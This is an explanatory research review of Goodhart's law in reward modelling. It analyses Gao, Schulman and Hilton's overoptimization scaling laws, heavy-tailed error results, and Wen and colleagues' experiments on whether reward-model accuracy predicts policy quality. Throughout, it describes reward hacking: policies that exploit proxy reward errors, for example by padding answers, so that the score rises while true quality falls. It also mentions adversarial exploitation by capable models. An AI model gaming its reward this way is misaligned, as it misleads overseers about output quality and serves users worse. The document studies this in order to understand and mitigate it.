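# Xueru Wen and coauthors on Goodhart's law: why equally accurate reward models can give different results when optimized

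## Reward models, Goodhart's law and the scaling laws of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to an answer. Developers of language models use it in place of a human judge. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and the developers then adjust a language model so that its answers score well. Researchers call the language model being adjusted the policy, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. To decide whether a reward model is good enough, developers usually look at its accuracy, which is the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the human label.

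Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, find that a reward model's accuracy only loosely predicts how good the resulting policy will be. Xueru Wen was at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and did the work as an intern at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Wen and several of the same coauthors also built *Cheems* (2025), which consists of a human-annotated benchmark for Chinese-language reward models and a set of training comparisons labeled by people and machines together.

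Accuracy may not be enough to judge a reward model, because developers measure it on a fixed set of answers and optimization then changes which answers the policy gives. By the end of training, the high-scoring answers may be quite unlike those in the test set. The resulting damage is hard to measure with human judges, because each measurement needs many new labels. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a design that three OpenAI researchers had introduced two years earlier.

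### A reward model in the place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022; published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept back 10% of the pairs for testing and trained smaller reward models on the rest, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Each was a proxy, an imperfect copy of the gold model learned from comparisons, just as an ordinary reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgment.

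They then optimized a policy against each proxy in two ways and tracked the gold reward, which the optimization never used. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, changes the policy's weights step by step to raise the proxy reward. With both methods, the gold reward first rose with the proxy reward, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization.

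One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy used to select the answer. The best of 10 answers by proxy reward was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and its gold reward was 0.55, slightly above the sponge's. Results for single prompts are therefore noisy, and the rise and fall in gold reward appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model is also a stand-in for the truth, and the experiment treats its scores as correct even though it scored the pothole above the right answer.

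To compare runs, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard each one had optimized. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. If π₀(y) is the probability of an answer y before optimization and π(y) its probability afterwards, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers that the optimized policy gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a policy that has not changed sits at zero. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the idea with a filter: if one throws away every answer outside some subset, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that subset's original probability. Keeping only the best 1% of answers, for example, amounts to log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n sampling Gao and colleagues used the formula

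KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which grows very slowly with n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a proof that this is an upper bound on the true divergence. It can overstate the change a good deal when the policy has few distinct answers: if a policy always gives the same answer, the best of a thousand is that answer again, and the policy has not moved at all.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

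The rise and fall of the gold reward is a case of Goodhart's law, now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can produce such a collapse, building on Garrabrant's blog post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). Answer length, which reward models easily reward in place of quality, can illustrate most of these mechanisms.

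Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. Suppose that longer answers are better on average, but with a good deal of scatter. The longest of a hundred answers will then probably be better than average, but not as good as its length suggests, because picking the longest favors answers whose length overstates their quality. Manheim and Garrabrant call this form the most fundamental, since any inexact measure produces it. It is also the mildest, since in Garrabrant's account someone who faces only this problem should still choose the option with the highest proxy value. That option is likely to be worse than its proxy value suggests, but no other option has a higher expected value.

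Extremal Goodhart arises when optimization reaches unusual cases where the normal link between proxy and goal fails. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model learns to reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point beyond the range of its training data. The researchers had seen this effect in other experiments, where optimized policies wrote very long answers to questions that called for short ones.

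In causal Goodhart, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because of some third factor, so raising the proxy directly doesn't improve the goal. For example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, but a policy that learns to pad its answers makes them longer without adding information. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes something close to this in models for legal reasoning. During training, the answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit, and the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The experimenters had designed the proxy to favor surface features of this kind, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have the flaw. By Garrabrant's test, causal Goodhart disappears when one only selects among cases that occur anyway. Strictly, then, it should affect PPO,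 which changes how the policy writes, more than best-of-n sampling, which only chooses among answers from the initial policy.

Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. Garrabrant's example is an aspiring basketball player who lies about his height. Answer length is not a natural example, since a policy can pad its answers without having any goal beyond the score. Gao and colleagues did not expect this form in their experiments because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. They warned that their results might not apply to models capable of such strategies.

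### The two fitted laws

Gao and colleagues found that they could describe the average gold reward with two short formulas. Both use d, the square root of the KL divergence, as the measure of distance from the initial policy. For best-of-n sampling,

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold reward. In the first formula, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β determines how quickly the curve bends down. Both α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods.

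A calculation with invented but convenient numbers shows how the best-of-n law behaves. Take α = 1 and β = 0.2. The peak lies at d = α/2β = 2.5, and its height is α²/4β = 1.25. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
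| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| about 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 25 | 5.00 | 0 |

Sampling four answers already achieves more than half of the maximum gain. The gain disappears at d = 5, but reaching that point would take about 200 billion answers to one prompt, which nobody will draw. With these coefficients, too much best-of-n sampling in practice only wastes computation and slightly reduces the gain. With a worse proxy, which has a larger β, the gain peaks at a smaller d and falls faster. Under the reinforcement learning law, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and vanishes at about 2.7 times that distance, compared with twice the peak distance under the best-of-n law.

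The formulas are empirical. Gao and colleagues tried various shapes and kept those that fitted the data and extrapolated best. The reinforcement learning formula is known to be wrong near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version extrapolated substantially worse. The best-of-n formula is better supported. Gao and colleagues settled on it using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then ran a new experiment up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), and the formula still held.

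As proxies grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, while in reinforcement learning a single value of α fit all sizes. The amount of training data had a less regular effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance, and above that more data helped. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion because it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. KL divergence was not a comparable measure across the two methods, since PPO moved much further than best-of-n sampling for the same gain. For a given proxy reward, however, the two gave rather similar gold rewards. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, a common safeguard that subtracts from the reward as the policy drifts from its starting point. It brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward at a given distance and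 worked much like stopping early, though they suspected that this result was sensitive to their training settings.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton also considered a question close to the one Wen and colleagues later studied. They hypothesized that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever combination of model size and data had produced that loss. (Validation loss is the prediction error on comparisons kept back for testing. Unlike accuracy, it also depends on how confident the proxy was.) They found only "some weak evidence" for this hypothesis.

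### What α and β might stand for

Gao and colleagues also interpreted their coefficients in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. If a proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected gold reward rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the proxy reward. Such noise can make the gold reward lag behind the proxy reward, but can't make it fall. Since the gold reward did fall, there must have been another cause.

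The proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d. If β were zero, the gold reward would also grow linearly, but more slowly, and Gao and colleagues take the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the gold reward's downward bend, the β term, mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the further the policy moves, the more of its answers lie outside the proxy's training data. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxies because larger reward models cope better with unfamiliar answers.

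This interpretation of the curves is plausible, but Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not test it separately. They did not independently estimate the noise in their proxies or check whether the failures were concentrated among the unusual answers. Their reading of α depends on the proxy reward being linear in d, but a straight line fit the proxy scores poorly. They expected causal Goodhart to look just like regressional Goodhart in their data, so α would include its effect too. The fall in gold reward is not conclusive either because, as they mention, noise that is not normally distributed might also produce one.

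The reading does have a consequence that an experiment could check. Suppose that developers collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model k times along the way, so that each stage covers only a distance of d/k. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining would then recover an amount βd log k and leave the loss in α unchanged. We would expect this if β came from unfamiliar answers, which fresh data make familiar, and the loss in α came from noise, which recurs with every new reward model. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment.

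### The scaling law in 2026

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. Gao and colleagues had been unable to find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of data, and that question remained open for longer.

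Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied a formula in September 2026. They find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget, the largest divergence from the initial policy that the developer allows. In their theoretical model every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two ceilings then apply. A policy that stays within K nats of its starting point cannot gain more than σ√(2K), however much it knows. And M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so that even perfect knowledge of all of them allows nothing better than picking the best, which is worth about σ√(2 log 2M) at most. The lower ceiling decides. Aouad and colleagues also construct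 policies that come within a constant factor of it, so the bound is not just a loose limit.

The first ceiling explains the early part of the 2022 curves, where the gold reward rose in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. The second gives a rule for when to stop optimizing, since a KL budget much larger than log M brings no further gain and risks overoptimization. It also means that adding data raises the ceiling very slowly. Taken at face value, the formula implies that doubling the ceiling set by 600 comparisons would take about 130 billion comparisons.

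Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached. They repeated the analysis with a second method, which reweights the sampled answers to imitate an ideal form of reinforcement learning. With noiseless labels, the square root of log M fitted these peaks with an R² (the share of the variation that a formula accounts for) of 0.97 to 0.99. In separate runs with the two smaller proxies, they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, and R² was still about 0.95 to 0.96.

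The evidence for the square root of log M is weaker than these figures suggest, because plain log M fits almost as well. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, log M had an R² of 0.990, against 0.992 for the square root, and it fit slightly better than the square root when that proxy's labels were noisy. The fits are similar because log M only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range its square root is nearly a straight line when plotted against log M. Statistical tests did favor the square root for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. The data clearly exclude growth in proportion to M or √M, which had R² values of 0.57 and 0.80 for the smallest proxy.

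The formula from Aouad and colleagues gives the best gain a developer can reach but, unlike the one from 2022, does not describe the decline that follows when optimization continues past that point. They leave tests with human preferences, and with policies whose weights change, to future work. Neither formula includes accuracy as a variable. Gao and colleagues relate the outcome to the size of the proxy and the distance the policy has moved, while Aouad and colleagues relate it to the number of comparisons and the KL budget. A developer who knows only that two reward models both score 80% therefore cannot use either formula to predict how the two policies will turn out.

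## What random error alone predicts at a given accuracy

To connect accuracy with the outcome of optimization, Wen and colleagues start from the simplest error that a reward model can have. They suppose that an answer's proxy reward r is its gold reward r* plus random noise z:

r = r* + z.

The derivation assumes that the noise is independent of the gold reward, so the proxy overrates good answers as often as bad ones. It also assumes that the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed around zero, with variances σ_r² and σ², and that the pairs in the accuracy test are drawn at random from the same distribution of answers. A further assumption, implicit in the paper, is that optimization selects answers only by their proxy reward, so answers with a given proxy reward are as good after optimization as before. Best-of-n sampling meets this condition by construction, but PPO may not.

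### The regressional identity

Gao and colleagues based their argument that normal noise can't make the gold reward fall on an identity, which is also the central step here. Under these premises, an answer with proxy reward c has an expected gold reward of

E[r* | r = c] = c · σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²).

Let s be the fraction. The covariance of the remainder r* − s·r with r is σ_r² − s(σ_r² + σ²), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the remainder's average is zero whatever the value of r. The expected gold reward is therefore s·c. On average, quality and random error contribute to a high score in proportion to their variances. Gao and colleagues also prove that the identity holds approximately for noise that is not normal, if the gold reward is normal and the noise stays within a narrow range.

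The same fraction applies to an optimized policy's average over all its answers. Wen and colleagues define d_π as the expected gold reward divided by the expected proxy reward after optimization, which here equals s. They call d_π the "degree of overoptimization", but a higher value means less overoptimization, so "retained share" is a clearer name.

### From noise to accuracy

The noise also determines how often the proxy ranks a pair wrongly. Wen and colleagues express the accuracy as

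accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ (1/(σ_r√π)) · e^(−x²/4σ_r²) · Φ(−x/(√2·σ)) dx.

Here x is the gap in gold reward between the two answers, and Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, gives the chance that the noise reverses a gap of that size. Wen and coauthors considered the equation too complex to solve analytically, so they computed the curve numerically.

An exact solution does exist, though it is not in their paper. Take the difference in gold reward between the two answers and the difference in noise, divide each by its standard deviation, and plot the pair as a point in the plane. The cloud of points then looks the same from every direction, so the probability of landing in a wedge is the wedge's angle divided by a full turn. The proxy misranks a pair when the noise difference has the opposite sign to the gold difference and is larger. Those pairs fill two opposite wedges, each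 with an angle θ whose tangent is σ/σ_r. The error rate is therefore 2θ/2π, or θ/π. The cosine of θ is the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward, which gives

accuracy = 1 − θ/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Statisticians call this Greiner's relation, after a 1909 paper. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives it as τ = (2/π) arcsin ρ. Here τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, which equals 2 × accuracy − 1. Mathematicians call the same formula Grothendieck's identity, as does *On eigenvalues of a high-dimensional Kendall's rank correlation matrix with dependence* (2021).

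Since ρ² equals σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²), the retained share follows directly from the accuracy:

d_π = ρ² = sin²(π(accuracy − 1/2)).

The paper's other measure is the normalised drop ratio (NDR), the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy divided by the gain from optimizing the gold reward itself. A higher NDR is better. Let m be the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Best-of-n sampling gains m standard deviations of gold reward when it selects with the gold reward, and ρ·m when it selects with the proxy. The expected NDR is therefore ρ for any n.

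| Accuracy | ρ (expected best-of-n NDR) | d_π (retained share) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

At 75% accuracy, the noise has the same variance as the gold reward. Half of the proxy reward then comes from noise, but the policy still gets 71% of the gain that a perfect reward model would have given it. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% nearly doubles the NDR, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds only 0.14.

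Both measures depend only on accuracy, so if two reward models of this kind have the same accuracy on the same test, their policies lose the same amount. Normal, independent noise therefore can't explain why equally accurate reward models give clearly different results. Either one of the premises is false or the measurements themselves are noisy.

Equal accuracy can still mean equal losses when a premise is false. Suppose the makers of a test choose pairs whose gaps in quality are twice as large as those in random pairs. A proxy with 75% accuracy on random pairs then scores 85%, and the table no longer applies. But two proxies with equal scores on that test still have equal noise, and so equal losses.

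Independence also turns out to matter less than normality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error be correlated with the gold reward while both remain normal. Write a for the variance of the gold reward, b for that of the error and c for their covariance. If a is larger than b, the expected gold reward of answers scoring above a high threshold m grows as

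m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Optimization still works, but at a different rate. The formula linking accuracy to ρ still holds, and the expected NDR is still ρ, because both require only that the proxy and gold rewards be jointly normal.

The retained share is more fragile because it depends on the proxy's scale. Halving every score of the proxy with 75% accuracy doesn't change how it ranks pairs or which answers it selects, but it raises d_π from 0.5 to 1. This affects how to read the experiments, because Wen and colleagues normalized the reward scores before estimating d_π. If normalizing gave both rewards the same variance, we should expect d_π to be ρ rather than ρ², which at 75% accuracy is 0.71 instead of 0.50.

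### Independent noise that is not normal

If the noise isn't normally distributed, accuracy can fail to predict loss at all, even if the noise is still independent of quality. For example, suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the proxy equals it for 99% of answers. The other 1% are no better or worse than the rest, but the proxy gives them a huge bonus of widely varying size, perhaps because they contain an odd phrase that the reward model overvalues.

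This proxy is about 99% accurate. Roughly 98% of pairs contain no bonus, and the proxy ranks all of them correctly. It ranks the other 2% correctly half the time, because the bonus determines the ranking. In best-of-n sampling, the proxy picks the answer with the highest gold reward if none of the n answers has a bonus, which happens with probability 0.99^n. Otherwise it picks the answer with the largest bonus, and that answer's expected gold reward is zero. The expected gain is therefore 0.99^n times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws.

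| Answers drawn (n) | Chance of no bonus | Gold gain with rare bonuses | Gold gain with normal noise at 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.39 | 1.54 |
| 25 | 0.78 | 1.53 | 1.96 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.0001 | 3.24 |

The gain peaks at about 1.53 between 20 and 25 answers and is almost zero at 1,000, while the gain from the proxy with normal noise keeps rising. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two proxies because it measures how often a proxy is wrong, not by how much.

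The example also shows that noise that is not normally distributed can make the gold reward rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues had suggested was possible. Independent noise can't, however, push the expected gold reward below its starting level, because a better answer always has at least as good a chance of reaching a given score as a worse one. A policy that ends up worse than it began is therefore stronger evidence of some other kind of error.

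In general, the prediction depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the correlation between goal and measure among only the top-scoring options. With independent normal error, this correlation falls toward zero, but extremely slowly. With error that follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the goal, it can become negative, in which case selecting harder makes results worse. Their rule of thumb for such thick-tailed error is that selecting the top 1% is safe only if the overall correlation is about 0.99995, and that with a correlation of 0.9, one should be no more selective than the top 49%.

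### Heavy-tailed error and KL penalties

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail to protect against reward model error when that error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

Their main theorem assumes that the proxy rewards of the initial policy's answers are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. Then there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy with such a small divergence can gain almost no gold reward. Neither result requires the error to be independent of quality.

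A policy can raise its average proxy reward with little KL divergence by giving extremely high-scoring answers very rarely. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t³. A policy that gives answers scoring above 1,000 once in a hundred times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by roughly 10 or more. The KL divergence is about 0.15 nats, less than that of picking the better of two answers. If the policy instead gives answers scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, its average rises by at least as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.0003 nats.

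The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training with an ordinary KL penalty, which could let the gold reward rise too. They worry more about setups that cap the divergence or adjust the penalty to hold the divergence at a target.

They also prove that when answers are selected only for having a proxy reward above a threshold, with no KL penalty, their expected gold reward can return to its initial average as the threshold rises. This holds when the error is independent of the gold reward and subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and the gold reward has a finite mean and a tail sufficiently lighter than the error's. The bonus example meets these conditions if the sizes of the bonuses follow a power law. If the error is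 independent but its tail falls faster than any exponential, as with normal noise, the expected gold reward instead grows without limit, provided that the gold reward has no upper bound.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the blog post by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa from which the paper grew, explains the contrast. Values of a normal variable become much rarer with each further step into the tail. Fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. If quality and error are both normal, a very high total therefore most likely comes from moderately high values of both. With heavy tails, it is more likely to come from a single enormous term than from two moderate ones, and if the error has the heavier tail, that term is nearly always the error.

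The evidence so far suggests that real reward models don't have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. A smaller reward model gave a similar result on random strings of tokens, but Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence they found in 1% of outputs would give a policy a KL divergence of 13.35 nats but raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

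These tests measured the reward rather than its error, but a heavy-tailed error is unlikely when the reward is light-tailed. A bonus as common as the one in the example above would have been obvious among 16,000 answers. A bonus given to one answer in 100,000 could easily have been missed, but it would hardly matter for best-of-1,000 sampling, since 99% of sets of 1,000 answers would not contain it. It would be more dangerous with PPO, which can make a rare answer common after finding it.

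### Is regressional Goodhart fundamental and unavoidable?

Wen and colleagues justify starting from random error by calling regressional Goodhart the "most fundamental and unavoidable" form. This is similar to Manheim and Garrabrant's argument about inexact measures.

This is nearly true. However, a proxy that always gives the cube of the gold reward is inexact but ranks every pair correctly, so selecting its top answer loses no gold reward. The gap between the reward that a proxy predicts and the reward that a policy gets is also avoidable in principle, because a noisy proxy with the right scale predicts correctly on average, as the halved scores showed. But if a proxy ranks some answers wrongly, selecting by it will unavoidably miss the best answer sometimes.

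Independent noise can remove 5% of the possible gain, as normal noise does at 90% accuracy, or nearly all of it, as rare bonuses do at 99%. Manheim and Garrabrant use normal noise as a "simple model" of regressional Goodhart, while Thomas and Kwa also count independent heavy-tailed error as regressional. On that broader definition, a reward model could depart from the curve Wen and colleagues computed and still show only regressional Goodhart.

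Nor does being unavoidable make independent noise the main source of loss. A trained reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so its errors depend on features of the text, and those features may well be related to quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this is why Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw gold rewards fall, since light-tailed error that is independent of quality would not have that effect. (They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may simply have had heavier tails than the ones they tested.)

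Kwa and colleagues give an example of how optimization can fail when the error depends on the gold reward. Let the gold reward be standard normal, and add normal noise with variance 4, but only to answers within one standard deviation of the average. All other answers get their exact gold reward. This proxy is more accurate than one with the same noise on every answer, which ranks 65% of pairs correctly. Yet under strong enough selection, nearly all the top scores come from answers near the average that received large positive noise, and the expected gold reward levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0, but among the noisy answers, those with a gold reward close to 1 are the most likely to pass a high threshold.) With the noise on every answer, the expected gold reward would keep growing, so the less accurate proxy eventually gives the better policy.

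## What Wen and coauthors measured

To test whether real reward models follow the regressional curve, Wen and colleagues trained ten of them and compared each with the other nine. All ten started from Meta's language model Llama-3-instruct-8B and learned from the same mixture of eight public collections of comparisons. The models differed because Wen and colleagues flipped a different share of the labels for each one, marking the worse answer as the preferred one. The flips overlapped as much as possible, so training sets with 5% and 15% of their labels flipped, for example, would disagree on exactly 10% of the pairs.

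Wen and colleagues then optimized a policy against each reward model, again starting from Llama-3-instruct-8B, using best-of-n sampling with n = 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. Each of the ten reward models served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 ordered pairs. The prompts were 2,733 questions from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models in which each question has a better and a worse answer. They measured each proxy's accuracy on these answer pairs, treating the gold model's ranking as correct.

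The outcome measure was the NDR. If the average gold reward is 0 for the initial policy, 1.5 after optimizing against the proxy and 2 after optimizing against the gold model with the same settings, the NDR is 0.75. A value of 1 means that optimizing against the proxy raised the gold reward as much as optimizing against the gold model did, and a negative value means that the policy ended up with a lower gold reward than it started with.

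Wen and colleagues call the NDR an estimate of "policy regret", which is confusing because regret is normally a loss, while a high NDR is good. When they write that accuracy is "positively related to policy regret", they mean that more accurate reward models gave better policies.

### How well accuracy predicted the outcome

| Measure of agreement between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
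| Spearman correlation (of ranks) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation (of values) | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.656 | 0.465 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.633 | 0.517 |

For the last row, Wen and colleagues took the proxy with the highest accuracy for each gold model, found where its policy ranked by NDR, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. A perfect predictor would score 1, while choosing one of nine proxies at random would score 0.31 on average.

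Wen and coauthors call the relationship a "weak positive correlation" in their abstract, which understates the best-of-n result. Ignoring ties, the Kendall's τ of 0.656 for best-of-n means that the more accurate of two cases has the higher NDR about 83% of the time. For PPO the figure is 73%. Someone choosing between two reward models by accuracy alone would therefore do much better than chance.

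Accuracy is better described as a weak guide for a developer choosing among good reward models. A correlation depends on how widely the cases are spread, and deliberately flipping labels produces reward models that differ a lot in accuracy. Developers more often compare models only a point or two apart. The correlation would be lower within that narrow range, where Wen and colleagues saw quite different outcomes at similar accuracy.

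The coefficients are also less certain than three decimal places suggest. Each reward model appears in 18 of the 90 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent. The PPO coefficient also appears unstable. In an appendix that varies the KL penalty, the Spearman correlation is 0.484 at a penalty of zero, compared with 0.610 in the main results for nominally the same setting. That difference is almost as large as the one between PPO and best-of-n sampling. Both PPO figures are consistent with what Wen and colleagues expected, which was that accuracy would predict best-of-n results better than PPO results because best-of-n sampling is more stable and stays closer to the initial policy.

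Wen and colleagues also tested whether the correlation was imperfect because the RewardBench answers came from other language models rather than from the policy being optimized. They measured accuracy again on answers sampled from the initial policy, Llama-3-instruct-8B. The correlation rose slightly for PPO, to 0.648, but fell to 0.644 for best-of-n sampling. For best-of-n sampling, the correlation was higher, at 0.703, with answers from Vicuna-7B, a model that was not involved in the optimization. The mismatch between the test answers and the initial policy's answers is therefore not the main reason the correlation is imperfect.

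Using more answers per prompt made the correlation with NDR somewhat stronger. With five answers per prompt, the best ranking measure Wen and coauthors tried had a correlation of 0.677 for best-of-n sampling and 0.688 for PPO, compared with 0.635 and 0.642 for accuracy on two answers per prompt.

### Departures from the regressional curve

If normal, independent noise were the only source of error, the retained share d_π would depend on accuracy alone. Wen and colleagues plotted the two against each other for best-of-n sampling. The computed curve is close to a straight line, but the measured points include outliers well away from it.

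Sampling error in the accuracies is too small to explain large departures. With 2,733 pairs and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points, which corresponds to a change of less than 0.02 in ρ.

Wen and colleagues then looked at how the gold reward changed as n grew, for two gold models. The gold reward hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for nearly all of them when the gold model had 15% of its labels flipped. The proxies' accuracies in these comparisons were roughly between 0.7 and 0.8.

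Normal noise alone would give an NDR of 0.59 at the bottom of that range and 0.81 at the top, so some spread among the proxies is unsurprising. But with normal noise, every curve would keep rising.

Wen and colleagues infer from this contrast that regressional Goodhart dominates in the case with little decline, and that "more complex Goodhart's effects" are at work in the other. They conclude that some variable not captured by accuracy also affects the outcome. They don't say which of the other forms of Goodhart's law is involved, and they did not run an experiment to separate them. They are a little more cautious in their conference slides, where they write that other effects "may be at play".

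The inference is reasonable for the case in which the gold reward fell. Majka and El-Mhamdi's result applies even when the proxy's error is correlated with the gold reward. If everything is jointly normal and the proxy is positively correlated with the gold reward, more selection raises the gold reward. This matters here because the gold model may be unreliable, having been trained on 15% wrong labels, and some of the proxies learned from cleaner data, so their errors could be correlated with the gold reward. Independent noise with rare but very large errors could also make the gold reward rise and then fall, as in the example with the bonuses, though tests by Kwa and colleagues suggest that such errors are less likely in real reward models.

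The fall shows only that the gold model and the proxies disagree about the answers the proxies rate highest, not which of them is wrong. The experiment treats the gold model as correct, but a gold model trained on wrong labels may score unusual answers inaccurately.

The case without a decline is weaker evidence for the regressional explanation than Wen and colleagues suggest, because they did not optimize very hard. Best-of-1,280 sampling has a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats by the usual formula, while Gao and colleagues went up to about 10. The invented best-of-n curve from earlier, which peaks at 6.25 nats, would rise all the way to n = 1,280 and look free of overoptimization, even though it contains a β term of the kind that Gao and colleagues blame mostly on extremal Goodhart. (The plots by Wen and colleagues seem to reach further because they used logarithms to base 2 in the formula.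 This gives a divergence of 9.3 instead of 6.2, and a distance d of 3.05 instead of 2.48.)

### Swapping gold and proxy

Another result in the appendix gives a cleaner test, although Wen and colleagues do not use it to make the following argument. Accuracy is symmetrical because it is the share of pairs that two models rank in the same order. The correlation ρ is also symmetrical, and if the rewards are jointly normal, the expected best-of-n NDR equals ρ. Swapping the gold model and the proxy should therefore change neither accuracy nor NDR.

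In Wen and colleagues' results, swapping the two reward models in a pair changes the NDR but not the accuracy. The 90 ordered pairs therefore contain 45 matched comparisons in which accuracy is the same and only the direction differs. The comparison also does not depend on whether the RewardBench pairs resemble the policy's answers, because joint normality would make the NDR symmetrical regardless of the test set used to measure accuracy.

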